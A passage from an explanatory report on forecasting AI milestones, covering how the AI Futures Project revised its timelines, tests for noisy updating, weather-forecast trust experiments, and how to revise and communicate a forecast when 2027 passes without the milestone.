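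A result that unlikely is also evidence against the model. Suppose a forecaster had thought there was a 10% chance that the model was badly wrong, in which case a speed-up this large had a 50% chance. If the model was right, the chance was 4%. After seeing the speed-up, the forecaster should put the chance that the model is badly wrong at:

(10% × 50%) ÷ (10% × 50% + 90% × 4%) = about 58%

The team looked for flaws in its model but reached no firm conclusion about the cause. It also tried several other methods. Simple extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. When the team kept only the runs of its model that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up, the median arrival date was February 2027. The team published quickly because it considered the subject urgent, and warned that the calculations might contain errors.

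The November post makes a stronger claim than the original prediction, although its title, which says the intelligence explosion will happen in 2027 "after all", sounds like a return to it. In April 2025, 2027 was only the most likely year, whereas the post uses "likely" in 2027 for a narrower milestone than AGI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a similar sentence from Kokotajlo that omits both "likely" and the condition about a slowdown.

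### Honest updating and noise

In 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier. Always moving in the same direction would be a worse problem than what can look like indecision here, because any change a forecaster can predict should already be in the estimate, as in the briefing on M.

Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland's median for AGI went from 2060 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031. If each move had been equally likely to be earlier or later, the chance of all five going in the same direction would have been 1 in 16. He was probably reacting too little each time. In 2022 he wrote that he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks. He had also been discounting short timelines because he thought people who work on AI safety were biased toward them. Since April 2025 his median has moved later, to 2035, and then earlier again, so his next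 move is harder to predict.

thezvi thinks many of the November revisions also corrected earlier underreactions, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. He worries, too, that some people are now overreacting and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected case. Naam's figures for real work at OpenAI, described earlier, give some grounds for that worry.

Frequent large reversals do suggest noise, and there is a way to measure them. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin showed in 2021 how much a rational forecaster's probability should move. If someone gives an event a probability of p, the squared changes in that probability, up to and including the final jump to 0% or 100%, should on average add up to:

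p × (1 − p)

If a forecaster starts at 30% and updates correctly, the squares of the changes should add up to 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on average by the time the outcome is known. If the forecaster goes from 30% to 60% and back twice, they already add up to 4 × 0.3² = 0.36 before the outcome is known. A forecaster who does this on many questions is reacting to things that carry little information.

The test works poorly on a single question because the formula gives only an average. On the podcast, Lifland recalled that in early 2026 Kokotajlo gave AGI about a 20% chance by the end of 2027, for which the formula gives an average total movement of 0.16. By November, the team's estimates ranged from 35% to 65%. A move from 20% to 50% counts as 0.09 and a move from 20% to 65% counts as 0.20, so Kokotajlo's movement could be below or above the average. The slowdown condition had also become explicit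 between the two sets of estimates.

An official can also ask whether anything happened between two estimates. One forecaster who commented on the AI Futures Project's April update first wrote that their views lay between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. Nothing in the outside world changed, but after going over their numbers again, they decided their views were close to Lifland's and admitted that those views "aren't that stable on reflection". A later change of similar size from the same person may therefore not mean much.

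### Trust after a miss

Officials may worry that if they publish a probability and the less likely outcome happens, nobody will believe their next forecast. Some of the best evidence on this comes from weather forecasts.

Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc published three experiments in 2012 in which participants managed a road maintenance company. On each trial, they saw a forecast of the overnight low temperature and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000, and not salting brought a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Salting was therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was above 1 in 6, or about 17%.

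Participants who saw the probability of freezing as well as the temperature made better decisions and trusted the forecast more than those who saw only the temperature. When the researchers made the forecasts less accurate, people who saw only the temperature became reluctant to act on them, but this effect was smaller among those who also saw the probability. Advice on whether to salt did not improve decisions by itself, but advice combined with a probability produced the best decisions.

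LeClerc and Joslyn used a similar task in 2015 to study false alarms, meaning nights when the advice was to salt but the temperature stayed above freezing. False alarms are unavoidable in this task. On a night with exactly a 1 in 6 chance of freezing, salting is just worth its cost, but the salt is unnecessary five times out of six. An adviser can reduce false alarms by warning less often, but will then miss some nights when salting would have been worthwhile.

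The researchers gave different groups different rates of false alarms. Very high and very low rates both led to worse decisions, while a slightly lower rate made no significant difference to how often people followed the advice. Adding a probability improved people's decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice. An AI adviser may therefore be wrong to protect a reputation by staying silent until M is more likely than not, since a measure with a 20% threshold requires a warning long before then.

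Sarah Jenkins and Adam Harris have studied single predictions, which are closer to the AI case. In experiments they published with Murray Lark in 2019, people read an expert's prediction that an outcome was unlikely, learned that it had happened, and rated the expert's credibility. The prediction used words, a number, a range of numbers, or words and numbers together. Experts lost the least credibility when they used only numbers, and a range worked as well as a single number. A briefing that gives both a word and a number should therefore put the number first.

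Later work by Jenkins and Harris found that the direction of the wording also matters. "Unlikely" and "a small chance" can both mean 20%, but the first draws attention to the event not happening and the second to its happening. If the event happens, people judge an expert who said "a small chance" more kindly than one who said "unlikely". "Could" presumably has the same advantage, so a speaker who says that M "could" arrive may get credit if it does, whatever probability they had in mind.

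These results don't fully apply to AI milestones. The participants salting roads saw many forecasts and learned each outcome almost at once, so they could judge how reliable the probabilities were. A minister may see only one or two AI milestones resolve in a whole term, and people may dispute whether they have. The participants also received the forecast directly, while most people heard about AI 2027's revision from newspapers. Weather services have long records, and nobody suspects them of exaggerating risks to raise money. The experiments are good evidence for including a number in a forecast, but much weaker evidence that the public will forgive forecasters if 2027 ends without AGI.

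### When 2027 passes without M

Forecasters can work out in advance how they should revise a forecast if nothing happens. The forecaster for the imaginary milestone M gave it a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. If it has not arrived by January 2028, that 10% is gone, and the remaining 90% has to be scaled up to 100%. The chance that M arrives by the end of 2028 is then:

20% ÷ 90% = about 22%

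The same division gives the rest of the new forecast.

| M arrives by the end of | Original forecast | Forecast in January 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | Did not happen |
| 2028 | 30% | 22% |
| 2029 | 40% | 33% |
| 2030 | 50% | 44% |
| 2035 | 70% | 67% |
| 2050 | 90% | 89% |
| Later or never | 10% | 11% |

One newspaper could accurately report that the chance of M *by the end of* 2028 has fallen from 30% to 22%, and another that the chance of M *during* 2028 has risen from 20% to 22%.

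The median moves from the end of 2030 to about the spring of 2032. This shift follows from the original forecast, which gave a 90% chance that M would not arrive by the end of 2027, though a critic might say that the forecaster has pushed the date back by more than a year. A median date tends to drift later while nothing happens and jump earlier when progress surprises people. The rule that future changes should average out to zero applies to the probability of arrival by a fixed date, not to the median.

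The forecast also becomes less precise. Its 90th percentile was the end of 2050, but it now falls after 2050 or doesn't exist, depending on how much of the last row is "never". AI Futures Project made a similar point about its own forecasts when it told a reader that the team might become less confident if timelines came to look longer, because the uncertainty would spread over more years.

The 22% already fully accounts for M not arriving, so an official who lowers it again because the forecaster "got 2027 wrong" is counting the same evidence twice.

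Other evidence from 2027 can still change the figure. Suppose AI systems made rapid progress on shorter research projects that year, and this was twice as likely if M would arrive in 2028 as if it would arrive later or never. The odds of arrival in 2028 would double from 20:70 to 40:70, a probability of about 36%. The forecaster would then think M more likely to arrive by the end of 2028 than they did originally, even though it had not arrived in 2027. If the progress was instead half as likely given arrival in 2028, the odds would be 10:70 and the probability 12.5%.

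### Writing the revision

The newspapers' mistakes, and the experiments on trust, suggest a procedure for announcing a change:

- Keep the same milestone, statistic and condition. If one of them has to change, give the new forecast in the old terms as well.
- Print the old and new distributions side by side, with the mode and median labeled. A reader who has both won't need to search for the old median or use the mode instead.
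- Give the evidence behind the change, and separate new measurements from new judgments and corrected errors. Say if outsiders can't check some of it.
- Say whether the old forecast was wrong or whether a less likely outcome simply happened.
- Record every forecast in a public log, including reviews that changed nothing.

The evidence is most useful when readers can put in their own assumptions. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. His simple method extrapolates the speed-up minus one, which has to grow from 1 to 19, or about 4.2 doublings. At his estimate of 5 months per doubling, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. A reader who thinks each doubling takes 8 months will get June 2029 and can see that the disagreement with Kokotajlo is about the doubling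 time.

Whether the old forecast was wrong depends on why it changed. In July 2025, Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033 partly because critics had found problems in the team's model, so his earlier forecast had contained a mistake. M's forecaster has nothing to correct in January 2028, having given a 90% chance that M would not arrive by the end of 2027. If the forecaster had instead given M a 90% chance of arriving by then, scaling up the remaining 10% would not be enough, because the miss would be a reason to doubt the method behind the whole forecast.

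If progress in 2027 was about as expected, the analysts who briefed the minister on M could write:

> M did not arrive by the end of 2027. We had put the chance that it would not at 90%. We now put the chance of M by the end of 2028 at 22%, down from 30%, and by the end of 2030 at 44%, down from 50%. Our median has moved from the end of 2030 to spring 2032, and 2028 is still the single most likely year. The definition of M and our assumptions about a halt in training have not changed. The forecast changed only because 2027 passed without M. Progress on shorter projects was close to what we expected, so we did not change the figures further. The full old and new forecasts are attached.

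The minister may also want to know whether the revision affects any decision. If a measure helps only when M arrives by the end of 2028, and is worthwhile only when the probability of that is at least 20%, it was worthwhile at 30% and still is at 22%. But the margin is now small enough that the minister should check the measure's cost again.

The log entry can be a single line with the date, the old and new figures, the reason for the change and the date of the next review. Analysts should not edit earlier entries, even to correct them, because a reader checking the analysts' calibration in 2030 will need the original forecasts. They should also log reviews that left the figures unchanged. Otherwise the log will contain only changes, and a steady forecaster will seem to change their mind constantly.
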